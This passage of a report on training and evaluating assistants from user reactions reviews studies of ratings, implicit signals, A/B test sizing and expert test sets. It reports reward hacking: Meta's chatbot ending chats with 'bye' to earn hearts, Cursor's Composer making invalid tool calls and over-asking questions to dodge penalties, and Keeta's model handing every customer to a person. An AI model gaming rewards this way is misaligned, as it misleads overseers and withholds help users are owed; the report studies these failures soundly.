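Hong, Zeng and colleagues report in *UXBench* (2026) that 40,000 sessions with a Chinese consumer assistant contained 65 clicks on the dislike button, but 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 written complaints. In another 756 cases, the user replied so quickly that they had probably only skimmed the answer.

These signals are plentiful but ambiguous. Hong and colleagues note that a user may share an answer because she likes it or because she wants to complain about it. The taxi question gives similar examples:

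| What the employee does | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again in other words | The answer missed the point | She has a second trip to claim for |
| Copies the answer | She can use it | She wants to show a colleague the mistake |
| Opens the travel policy | She doubts the answer | She wants to read about hotels too |
| Corrects the limit | The assistant was wrong | She remembers last year's limit |
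| Leaves without replying | She has what she needs | She has given up |

The coding assistant Cursor has a clearer signal than a workplace chat assistant because it can detect whether programmers keep its edits. A workplace assistant can rarely detect what users do with its answers.

Context can help to decide between different readings of a user's behaviour. In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page suggests that the page was useful, but when an AI-written summary appears above the results, the same long visit may mean that the summary left something out. To predict users' satisfaction with such summaries, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, gave a language model the question, the summary, the user's actions and the text of any page the user had seen or opened. The model explained each action and marked it as positive,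 negative or neutral before predicting a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. After reinforcement learning, it predicted users' scores better than earlier methods did.

Wang and colleagues still needed ratings. Their larger dataset contained 6,589 searches where users had answered a pop-up question about the summary. A company could similarly ask a small random sample of employees for ratings and use them to learn how users' behaviour relates to their ratings in its own assistant.

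Mouse movements and gaze can also help predict which answer a user prefers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers reading chatbot answers, and used webcams to track their gaze. Models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Adding the recordings raised this to 64%. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, probably because people have to scroll through long answers. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so recordings of busy employees may be less informative. It would also be hard to justify watching staff through their webcams for a gain of nine percentage points.

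### How a language model labels a reply

A written reply gives a labelling model more information than a click does. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label users' messages in 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. They gave it nine signs of satisfaction to look for, including praise and gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, including requests for revision and corrections of facts. An earlier project had derived the original versions of these lists from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

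GPT-4 found at least one sign in 12.8% of the conversations. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The experts agreed with one another about as well.

Gratitude is a weak sign of success, because people also thank an assistant politely for failed work. The first step in the labelling prompt in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) is therefore to decide whether the user's reply is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and a change of subject count as unclear, and only a clear verdict receives a score.

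Finding the feedback in a whole conversation is harder than classifying a message already known to contain some. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. If 300 messages in a company's log contained feedback, a model this accurate would find 108 of them and wrongly flag 69 messages that had none. Stronger models should do better, but a company needs to label a sample by hand to measure the improvement.

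### Complaints as training pairs

Shi and colleagues turned their labels into 20,281 preference pairs. The answer a user complained about became the rejected one. GPT-4 summarised what she seemed to want, such as a more precise answer, and wrote a preferred answer to match. The user never saw that answer, so it is a guess about what would have pleased her.

They then trained three small models of the time with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 wrote both answers and chose the better one without any user feedback. The win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, were:

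| Model | Before | After training without user feedback | After training with user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved without user feedback. Feedback raised the scores of two of the models by about two points and lowered the third's by about one. When the models wrote their own training answers instead of relying on GPT-4, all three scored one to four points higher with feedback. These differences may be partly due to the prompts, which were different in the two datasets.

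Liu, Zhang and Choi made a more controlled comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions that had led to complaints, once given the complaint and once given only the question. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one set of answers or the other. The conversations came from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, the collection that Shi and colleagues had used.

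| Model and source | Short questions, without complaint | Short questions, with complaint | Hard questions, without complaint | Hard questions, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints helped in three of four cases on the 80 short questions in MT-Bench, but hurt in all four on 500 hard questions from WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. The two benchmarks use different scales.

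One explanation from Liu, Zhang and Choi is that complaints often reveal a wish the user had not stated, while WildBench's requests are already clear. Suppose an employee asks, "Can I claim the taxi?", and then complains, "I meant the one in Munich." If the company rewrites the first answer to mention Munich and trains on it, the model learns to guess details missing from the question. When an employee's question is already complete, a model that sticks to what was asked would serve them better.

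They also tried KTO, which uses only whether a reaction was good or bad. Training Vicuna this way on LMSYS conversations left its score on the short questions unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on the hard ones from 26.0 to 21.3. Some of the praise in these logs was harmful to learn from because users had praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Can a model judge in the user's place?

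The experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that such disappointing results may also arise because the judge misses the improvement. Liu, Zhang and Choi's reward model, for example, scored the answer written with the complaint in view higher in only 48% of LMSYS cases, even when given the complaint. In real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own judge chose the large model's revisions written without feedback 55% of the time and those written with feedback 33%, although the latter fixed more of the faults.

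To find out why, they examined the answers in which they had planted errors, such as a missing step, a swapped name or number, or a reversed condition. The model made more changes to content when it had feedback and more changes to tone and formatting when it didn't, and the judge seemed to reward the changes to tone and formatting. The judge was also worse at recognising corrections it could not have made without feedback. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer in 72% of such cases, compared with 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error alone.

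A biased judge probably doesn't explain all of Liu, Zhang and Choi's results. They used GPT-4 with the same judging instructions on both benchmarks, so a general bias against answers shaped by feedback should have lowered the scores on short questions too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had models revise answers but did not train any models. Their evidence therefore shows that complaints contain useful information, but not that a particular training method can extract it.

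The amount of information in the feedback also matters. When the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, the equivalent of a thumbs-down, the gain was about a third as large as when the user explained the correction.

Predicting users' reactions is difficult for models even when no revision is involved. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,000 answers from the Chinese assistant. Users had reacted badly to half of these answers. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good answers but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised just 12% of the bad ones. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on users' reactions recognised 72% of the bad answers and was slightly more accurate overall. A company that wants a model to judge in its users' place should therefore train it on how those users reacted.

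In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models on real conversations to play the user, including a private reaction and a score for every answer. When used as rewards for reinforcement learning, these scores worked as well as those of a separate judge and cut the computing needed by more than half. A simulator like this could make a small log more useful, but like an outside annotator, it lacks information about the employee's own situation.

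### Training on the next message

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels, rewritten answers or judges. It relies on a model often being able to identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply.

The model first calculates how probable each token of its old answer was. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt, as a hint from the future. The training signal for token i is:

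Aᵢ = ln( π(yᵢ | x, o) / π(yᵢ | x) )

Here x is the conversation up to the question, yᵢ is the token, o is the user's next message and π is the model. Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes a token more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the assistant wrote "You can claim up to 80 euros" and the employee replied, "The limit is 60 now." The model gives "80" a probability of 60% without her reply and 10% with it, so the signal for that token is ln(0.1 / 0.6), or −1.79. The word "euros" is equally probable with or without her reply, so its signal is zero. This method therefore penalises the number, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalised the whole sentence. If she had instead asked about the cafeteria menu, the signal would have been close to zero for every token.

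Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 of the WildFeedback conversations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly on all five tests. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. Training this smaller model to imitate the logged answers instead halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. The gains therefore did not come from the logged answers themselves, unlike most of eBay's improvement.

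Those 14,000 conversations came from a set that Shi and colleagues had already filtered for feedback. With randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model's AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. A company would probably still benefit from selecting the informative replies first.

The method cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. If the assistant correctly says 60 euros and the employee insists on 80, that reply may push the model towards the wrong number. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also reward misleading or rule-breaking answers, perhaps deliberately. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that interprets the reply. For a workplace assistant, adding the current policy as well seems sensible, but they did not test this.

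### Judging whether employees reached their goals

Companies can also evaluate an assistant using follow-up messages without training on them. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Amazon with AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions about HR, IT and expenses and can book meeting rooms.

They divided each conversation into goals, such as finding out whether a taxi is claimable, and had three language models judge every turn. They took the majority judgement, and people settled cases where all three models disagreed. A goal counted as a success only if every answer towards it was good. It counted as a failure if the employee had to do the extra work of rephrasing her question, even if she then got the right answer.

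The success rate was 78% across a sample of 1,915 goals and 66% for goals that took two or more turns. Users gave explicit negative feedback in only 0.9% of single-turn sessions and 2.65% of longer ones, so ratings alone would have missed most of the 427 failed goals. The models also attributed 38% of failures to the assistant retrieving nothing relevant, 27% to it misunderstanding the question, and 16% to it retrieving the wrong material.

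AIDA's success rate rose from 63% to 79% over six months. Piskala and colleagues credit better sources, better routing, stronger models and new abilities such as asking for clarification. The team used the judgements to find what needed repair and to check whether the repairs had worked, but did not train the answering model on them.

Human reviewers agreed fully with the models in about 75% of cases. They disagreed with the models about how to divide the conversation into goals or how good a turn was in 13% of conversations, and about the cause of failure in 17%. More seriously, Piskala and colleagues concede that the method may miss fluent but false answers, because nobody checks the facts independently.

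The longer conversations at AIDA also show why a workplace assistant should not rely on the signals used for entertainment chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot designed to be engaging. Its developers selected training answers partly by how likely the user was predicted to keep chatting, and they call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. When an employee asks about an expense claim, another message is more likely to mean that the last answer failed.

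### Which signals to train on

Implicit feedback best makes up for missing ratings when users notice a fault and react to it. A rephrased question is especially useful for improving the search. If an employee found nothing with "taxi" but found the travel policy with "airport transfer", the company can label the policy as a missing result for the first search, whether or not the employee was annoyed.

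Users' corrections provide more information about the answering model than thanks or copied text, once someone has checked the corrections against the current policy. Thanks and copied text don't show that the answer was right, so they are better suited to tracking trends.

Silence should stay unlabelled, like a missing rating. Written reactions don't remove the selection bias either, because the users Shi and colleagues studied were about twice as likely to write feedback when dissatisfied.

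The employee who reads that she can claim 80 euros may copy the figure into her expense form, thank the assistant and close the window. Every signal in the chat log is positive, and a panel of models judging only the conversation would probably rate it a success. The first sign of a problem is the finance department's rejection of part of her claim, which the chat log won't include unless the company connects the assistant to the finance system.

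## Has training on users' reactions improved deployed assistants?

Three companies have described training a live assistant on its users' reactions, and each reported better figures afterwards. None of them trained a workplace assistant on its own users' interface ratings. Meta used an interface rating, but on a consumer chatbot that people also use for companionship. The coding assistant Cursor serves people at work, but it learns from what they do with its code. Intercom's customer support assistant, Fin, is the closest in design because it retrieves a company's own documents and answers from them. It is trained on whether the customer's problem was solved, which Intercom partly infers from the customer not replying.

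### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. At that rate, NVIDIA's internal assistant, which gets about 2,000 questions a week, would collect about two hearts in that time. Meta had enough traffic to assemble a million examples, 100,000 of them with a heart. It used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, although most people who like an answer leave nothing.

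This classifier did well on two tests. In the first, it compared answers that had received a heart with answers that had not, all from conversations later than its training data. It scored the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The answers in each pair came from different conversations, so it may partly have been recognising the kind of chat in which people leave hearts. For the second test, Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts. The classifier scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users left hearts when the versions went live. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be nearer 0.8, but even that would help a company reject an unpopular version before its users saw it.

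Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on ratings of single answers can learn to compare answers to the same question. They kept one answer from each pair in a public preference dataset and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these labels picked the preferred answer in new pairs only about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal above 100,000 examples, far more than the 1,224 NVIDIA had.

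Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards: helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions of the model, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version received at least a million prompts in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions.

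| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues' margin of error runs from 19% to 37% for this gain and from 1% to 19% for the smaller one. They treated every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned people to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true margins are wider. The larger gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero after correcting for this, but the smaller one might not.

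The helpfulness score drops by 0.25 at the higher weight, which implies, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. At the lower weight of 0.1, they would prefer it about 52% of the time, so the loss is small.

The chatbot's manner changed most. Its answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the higher weight learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when users had not asked to leave. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward by means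 that do not serve the reward's purpose.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which a workplace assistant seldom provides. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A model trained this way might learn to wish the employee a safe journey but would learn little about whether she can claim 60 euros or 80. Meta's experiment is good evidence that training on sparse ratings from a chat interface can raise those ratings, but it gives no reason to expect more accurate answers.

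Han and colleagues suggest that future training should use the threshold method described earlier, rewarding an answer for being likely to get a heart only if it also scores high on helpfulness. In Meta's experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply that said goodbye too early could earn the full heart reward without being checked for helpfulness.

### Kept edits at Cursor

Cursor's model, Composer, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version through a set of coding tests and releases it if scores have not dropped significantly.

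Unlike most companies, Cursor gets reactions fast enough to use them in online training. They arrive within an hour of most edits, so its model can learn almost entirely from answers it has just written. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy and needs large batches. A workplace assistant that answered 2,000 questions a week and used 5,000 tokens for each, including the retrieved passages, would take about two years to collect one billion tokens.

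In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and do not say whether the percentages are relative. The gains are credible for a company with so much traffic, but outsiders cannot judge how certain they are.

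Composer also learned two ways to cheat. The first was to make an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so the model was not penalised for these failures. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

The other method was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Clarifying questions are often welcome, but however many the model asked, the reward never gave it a reason to go back to editing. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

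A workplace assistant could learn the same habit. If users rate answers but not questions, the model can avoid a thumbs-down by asking "Which trip do you mean?" whenever the travel policy is hard to apply. A company that left refusals out of its training data would repeat Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls. The company can catch both problems more easily if it tracks how often the assistant answers, asks questions and refuses, as well as its ratings.

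Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. This makes sense for code, which programmers can test by running it. But an employee who copies the wrong taxi limit from the assistant into her expense form has also kept the assistant's work, and neither she nor the company has any reason to object at that moment.

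### Resolutions at Intercom

Intercom sells Fin, an assistant that other companies use to answer their customers' questions. (Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, as reported in Roche's *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates* (2026).) Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) says the company's own model, Apex 1.0, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 in March 2026 as the model that writes Fin's answers to nearly all English chats and emails.

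According to VentureBeat, Intercom built its Apex model by taking an open-weight model, which it declined to name, and training it by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. By the company's figures, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%. Apex also invented things 65% less often than Sonnet 4.6. Intercom says the comparisons came from six months of tests in live use. At one large gaming client, the resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight.

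These figures depend on what counts as a resolution. According to Fin's pricing page, a resolution is *confirmed* if the customer replies to the last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and *assumed* if she leaves or is silent for 24 hours without asking for more help. The client pays $0.99 either way. A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person. If she returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge.

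A client posting on Intercom's forum as bosbeest (2025) complained that Fin recorded an assumed resolution even when the client's staff had spotted a wrong answer and corrected it before the customer could ask for a person. In Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck*, the company argues that charging per resolution makes all its employees want resolutions that really work. This argument is less convincing because an assumed resolution earns the company no less than a confirmed one.

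Intercom has a check on this problem, which its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, explained in an interview with Bronsdon (2026), *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*. The company treats confirmed resolutions as its main measure, and expects the ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions to stay roughly constant when it changes the model. Suppose an old model has 300 confirmed and 400 assumed resolutions in 1,000 conversations, and a new one has 300 and 440. The resolution rate has risen from 70% to 74%, but the ratio has also risen, from 1.33 to 1.47, so the extra 40 customers may have given up. If the new model were simply better, the 740 resolutions would probably include about 317 confirmed and 423 assumed.

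Reid also said that slower replies raise the resolution rate, perhaps because customers think the assistant has done more work. This strengthens the case for Apex, which starts to reply 0.6 seconds sooner than the next-fastest model Intercom tested. It also gives other companies a reason to compare two versions at the same speed.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from training on resolutions. Intercom compared Apex with other companies' models, not with the same model before that training. Intercom also did not publish a rate for Sonnet 4.0, the model Apex replaced. It says none of the later Claude models it tested, including Opus 4.5, did better than Sonnet 4.0 at this task. If so, Apex's average gain over its predecessor may have been less than two points, and the gaming client's seven-point gain was unusually large.

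Apex 2.0 raises the same difficulty. Fin says on its product page that customers confirm 8.6% more resolutions than with Apex 1.0, and that the model hallucinates 16.5% less. But Fin also says that Apex 2.0 combines a stronger base model with new training data. The 8.6% is probably relative, since Fin elsewhere describes the two-point gain of Apex 1.0 as "2.8% higher". If so, a client with a confirmed resolution rate of 30% would reach 32.6%.

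The improvements to search may matter more for a company with a similar assistant. According to Bronsdon's summary of the interview, Fin's resolution rate rose from 30% at launch to nearly 70%, and the vast majority of this gain came from the systems around the main language model. These included a retriever that Intercom trained on resolutions in live use, a custom ranker and a small model that restates the customer's question. This agrees with the evidence from Argonne and Airbnb that better search can improve a RAG assistant more than training the model that writes the answers can.

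### Preference training can also make support worse

Two studies of customer support report that preference training made their models worse. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that learned by imitation to predict the next action in a support case, with 76.0% accuracy. Further training with DPO reduced accuracy to 70.0%, and a related method, APO, reduced it to 68.7%.

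The other study, *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), comes from Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers trained a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service across seven regions. They had a small set of the model's mistakes, each with a verified correction. Preference optimisation on this set taught the model to hand every customer over to a person immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the same corrections also failed. Like Composer's clarifying questions, an immediate handover avoids the mistakes the model might make if it attempted the task.

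The method that worked at Keeta resembles the one described earlier that trains on the user's next message. The model wrote its own decision, and a copy of the model that could also see the diagnosis and the correction supplied the target probabilities. The model trained this way passed 94.1% of the cases. The corrections came from a separate review process that used a stronger model, not from customers. Keeta collected star ratings but used them only to compare the new model with the old one.

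These failures show that preference training, even on good labels, can make an assistant worse, so a company has to measure the result. They don't prove that DPO is unsuitable for support.

### How many ratings a test needs

An A/B test of the old and new versions is the obvious way to measure improvement. A company should randomly assign people, rather than questions, to versions, so that an employee who rephrases a question gets the same assistant both times. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy* assigned customers this way and checked that the two groups were similar before the test. Both versions should run at the same time. If the old assistant answered questions in November and the new one in December, a change in approval might only reflect the questions people ask before the holidays.

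The number of ratings needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the old approval rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Shukla and colleagues report that 729 of 1,224 ratings at NVIDIA were thumbs-up, an approval rate of about 60%. To detect a rise to 65%, the company would need about 1,470 ratings for each version (7.85 · (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05²). NVIDIA collected its ratings over three months, at about 94 a week, so collecting the 2,940 ratings for both versions would take about 31 weeks.

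| Rise in approval | Ratings per version | Time at 94 ratings a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 350 | 7.5 weeks |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 | 31 weeks |
| 60% to 62% | 9,330 | Nearly four years |

Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. A two-point gain, about what Intercom reports for Apex, would be too small to detect at NVIDIA's scale. Fin handles over two million conversations a week, and nearly all of them can be counted, so it could collect enough outcomes to detect such a gain in under an hour and a half. Large companies can therefore improve an assistant through many small, tested changes, while a small company can verify only the big ones.

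If a company stops after three months with 612 ratings per version, it has only about a 44% chance of detecting a true five-point gain, so failing to find one would be little evidence that the assistant hadn't improved. Checking every week and stopping at the first significant difference is worse, because the repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm well above 5%.

The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, but they are not if a few people give many of them. If the average rater gives five ratings, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of about 1 + (5 − 1) · 0.2, or 1.8, and the 31 weeks become 56. If one person gives 30% of the ratings, as at Adobe, the result may depend largely on which version that person gets. A simple precaution is to calculate one approval rate per person and compare the averages.

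Long tests are normal outside chat too. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day A/B test, run in two provinces, of a system that learned to rank sales leads from the results of past sales. The 4.7% gain in one province was barely significant (p = 0.047, where 0.05 is the usual limit). In that time, a company's travel policy might change twice, and with it the answers a workplace assistant should give.

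A company can shorten the test by measuring something that every conversation provides. For example, a panel of language models judged that employees using AIDA, Amazon's internal assistant, reached their goals 78% of the time. To detect a rise to 80%, a company would need about 6,500 judged goals for each of the two versions it compares. That takes six or seven weeks at 2,000 questions a week, with one goal per question. The models may overlook fluent false answers, so this test can show whether conversations go more smoothly but not whether the answers are right.

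### Better ratings for the same answers

Even a large and well-run A/B test only compares ratings, which can improve even if the answers do not. In the earlier example of selection bias, 800 of 1,000 users were satisfied, but 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down gave an approval rate of 44%. Suppose a new version satisfies the same 800 people but apologises more politely, so that only 8% of dissatisfied users rate it instead of 10%. The number of thumbs-down falls to 16, and approval rises to 50%.

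Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the new version changes who rates. Reporting thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately, as shares of all answers, helps a little. In this example, thumbs-up stay at 1.6% of answers while thumbs-down fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. The company can then see that the whole improvement comes from fewer thumbs-down, but it still can't tell whether users had less to complain about.

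Ratings can also depend on things other than correctness. Meta's assistant received more heart reactions when its replies were more cheerful, and OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025 after its A/B tests looked good. A workplace assistant might get better ratings by not telling the employee that she must pay the other 25 euros herself.

Users' ratings can also fail to reflect an improvement. Jiang, Lei and colleagues ran their model and GPT-5.4 side by side in live service and compared the share of ratings with four or five stars. The first version's share was 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's (p = 0.03), and the last version's was 1.7 points above it, which they describe as parity. On a fixed set of 559 simulated cases, however, reviewers found a serious fault in 1.97% of the last version's conversations, compared with 4.60% of GPT-5.4's. If the review is right, the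 last version had serious faults in fewer than half as many conversations as GPT-5.4, a difference that customers' ratings barely reflected.

That review needs some caution because a language model carried it out, and 1.97% of 559 cases is only 11 conversations. The contrast is still to be expected if faults are rare, because when about 97 conversations in 100 are acceptable either way, removing the worst three cannot change average satisfaction much. Those three may, however, matter most to the employer.

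### A fixed test marked by experts

A fixed test set measures correctness directly. The company draws a few hundred questions at random from the log, whether or not anyone rated the answers, and adds some rare but important ones. Experts write down what a correct answer to each question must and must not contain. For the question about the 85-euro taxi, the answer must give the 60-euro limit and must not imply that the firm will pay the rest. The old and new versions of the assistant then answer every question, and experts mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

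Because both versions answer the same questions, the test needs far fewer cases than a comparison of ratings. Suppose that there are 300 questions and the old version gets 240 right (80%), while the new one gets 255 right (85%). If two separate groups of 300 questions had produced these results, the difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.11). With the same questions, the company can ignore all those on which the versions agree. If the new version corrected 25 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, the test statistic is:

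z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so 300 questions are enough to detect a five-point gain. Detecting the same gain from ratings would take 2,940 of them. The 10 spoiled answers are also worth reading. If most of them concern expense limits, the company may prefer the old version despite its lower score.

Keeta's test shows how to make such a set hard to game. In its simulation, a refund happens only if the model calls the refund tool, so the model gains nothing by just telling the customer that the money is on its way. The simulated customer knows only what a real one would have seen, and neither the customer nor the model can see the marking criteria. For a workplace assistant that only answers questions, the equivalent is to mark the facts in an answer separately from its tone.

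The test questions must stay out of the training data, and the answer key must match the current rules. When Keeta changes its procedures, it builds a new test from the current ones, freezes it and runs every candidate on it. Jiang, Lei and colleagues warn that scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. If the taxi limit rises to 70 euros, the company should correct the key and run both assistants again instead of comparing the new score with last year's.

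Small differences on a fixed test can also be due to chance. Over five rounds of training, the Keeta model's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, which is about six more correct answers out of 559. As at Argonne, a company should run the unchanged assistant twice to see how much its score varies without training.

A company can't learn from a test set whether employees find the answers clear, or whether they now ask about things nobody thought to include. At Keeta, a candidate version must first match the current one on a fixed test, then compare well with GPT-5.4 when used by real customers, and finally get a person's approval. The test score averages the simulation result with the share of conversations free of serious faults, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. A separate minimum score would be safer for expense limits and other firm rules.

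A company with 94 ratings a week can follow the same order. It can use the expert test to decide whether the new version is accurate enough to release, then track approval over a few weeks of live use, which can reveal a large drop but not a small gain. If approval rises while the test score falls, the company should keep the old version.

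## Can users tell whether an answer is right?

Users' ratings can fail to match accuracy because people mostly ask a workplace assistant about things they don't know. An employee claiming a taxi fare can't recognise a wrong expense limit just by reading it, but she can judge whether the answer is polite, thorough and confident, so her thumbs-up may reflect those qualities instead.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, though length mattered less than half as much when the question asked for a simple fact, as many workplace questions do. They also tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting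 citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.273), though in neither case did the study show that the citations caused the votes.

### Now, later or never

The value of a rating depends on when the user can find out whether the answer was right. An employee who asks how to reconnect to the office network tries the steps and knows within minutes. The employee with the taxi receipt finds out weeks later, when the finance department pays or rejects her claim.

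Some users never find out that an answer was wrong. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay for taxis. He files no claim, so nobody corrects him, and he may thank the assistant for a clear answer.

### What small models learned from thanks

In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Sirisilp Kongsilp tested what happens when a model keeps training on the reactions of users who can or cannot see the result. The models were small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On each simulated day, a model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge decided which had gone well. Overnight fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate the accepted attempts. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

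Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The simulated shoppers knew whether the purchase was right. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13 out of 100 on requests it never practised. The score after training depended on the judge:

| Who accepted the attempts | Score on day 14 | Later score |
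|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | About 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27, down from 55 on day 7 | 5 after a year, in a version that also read the shopper's words |
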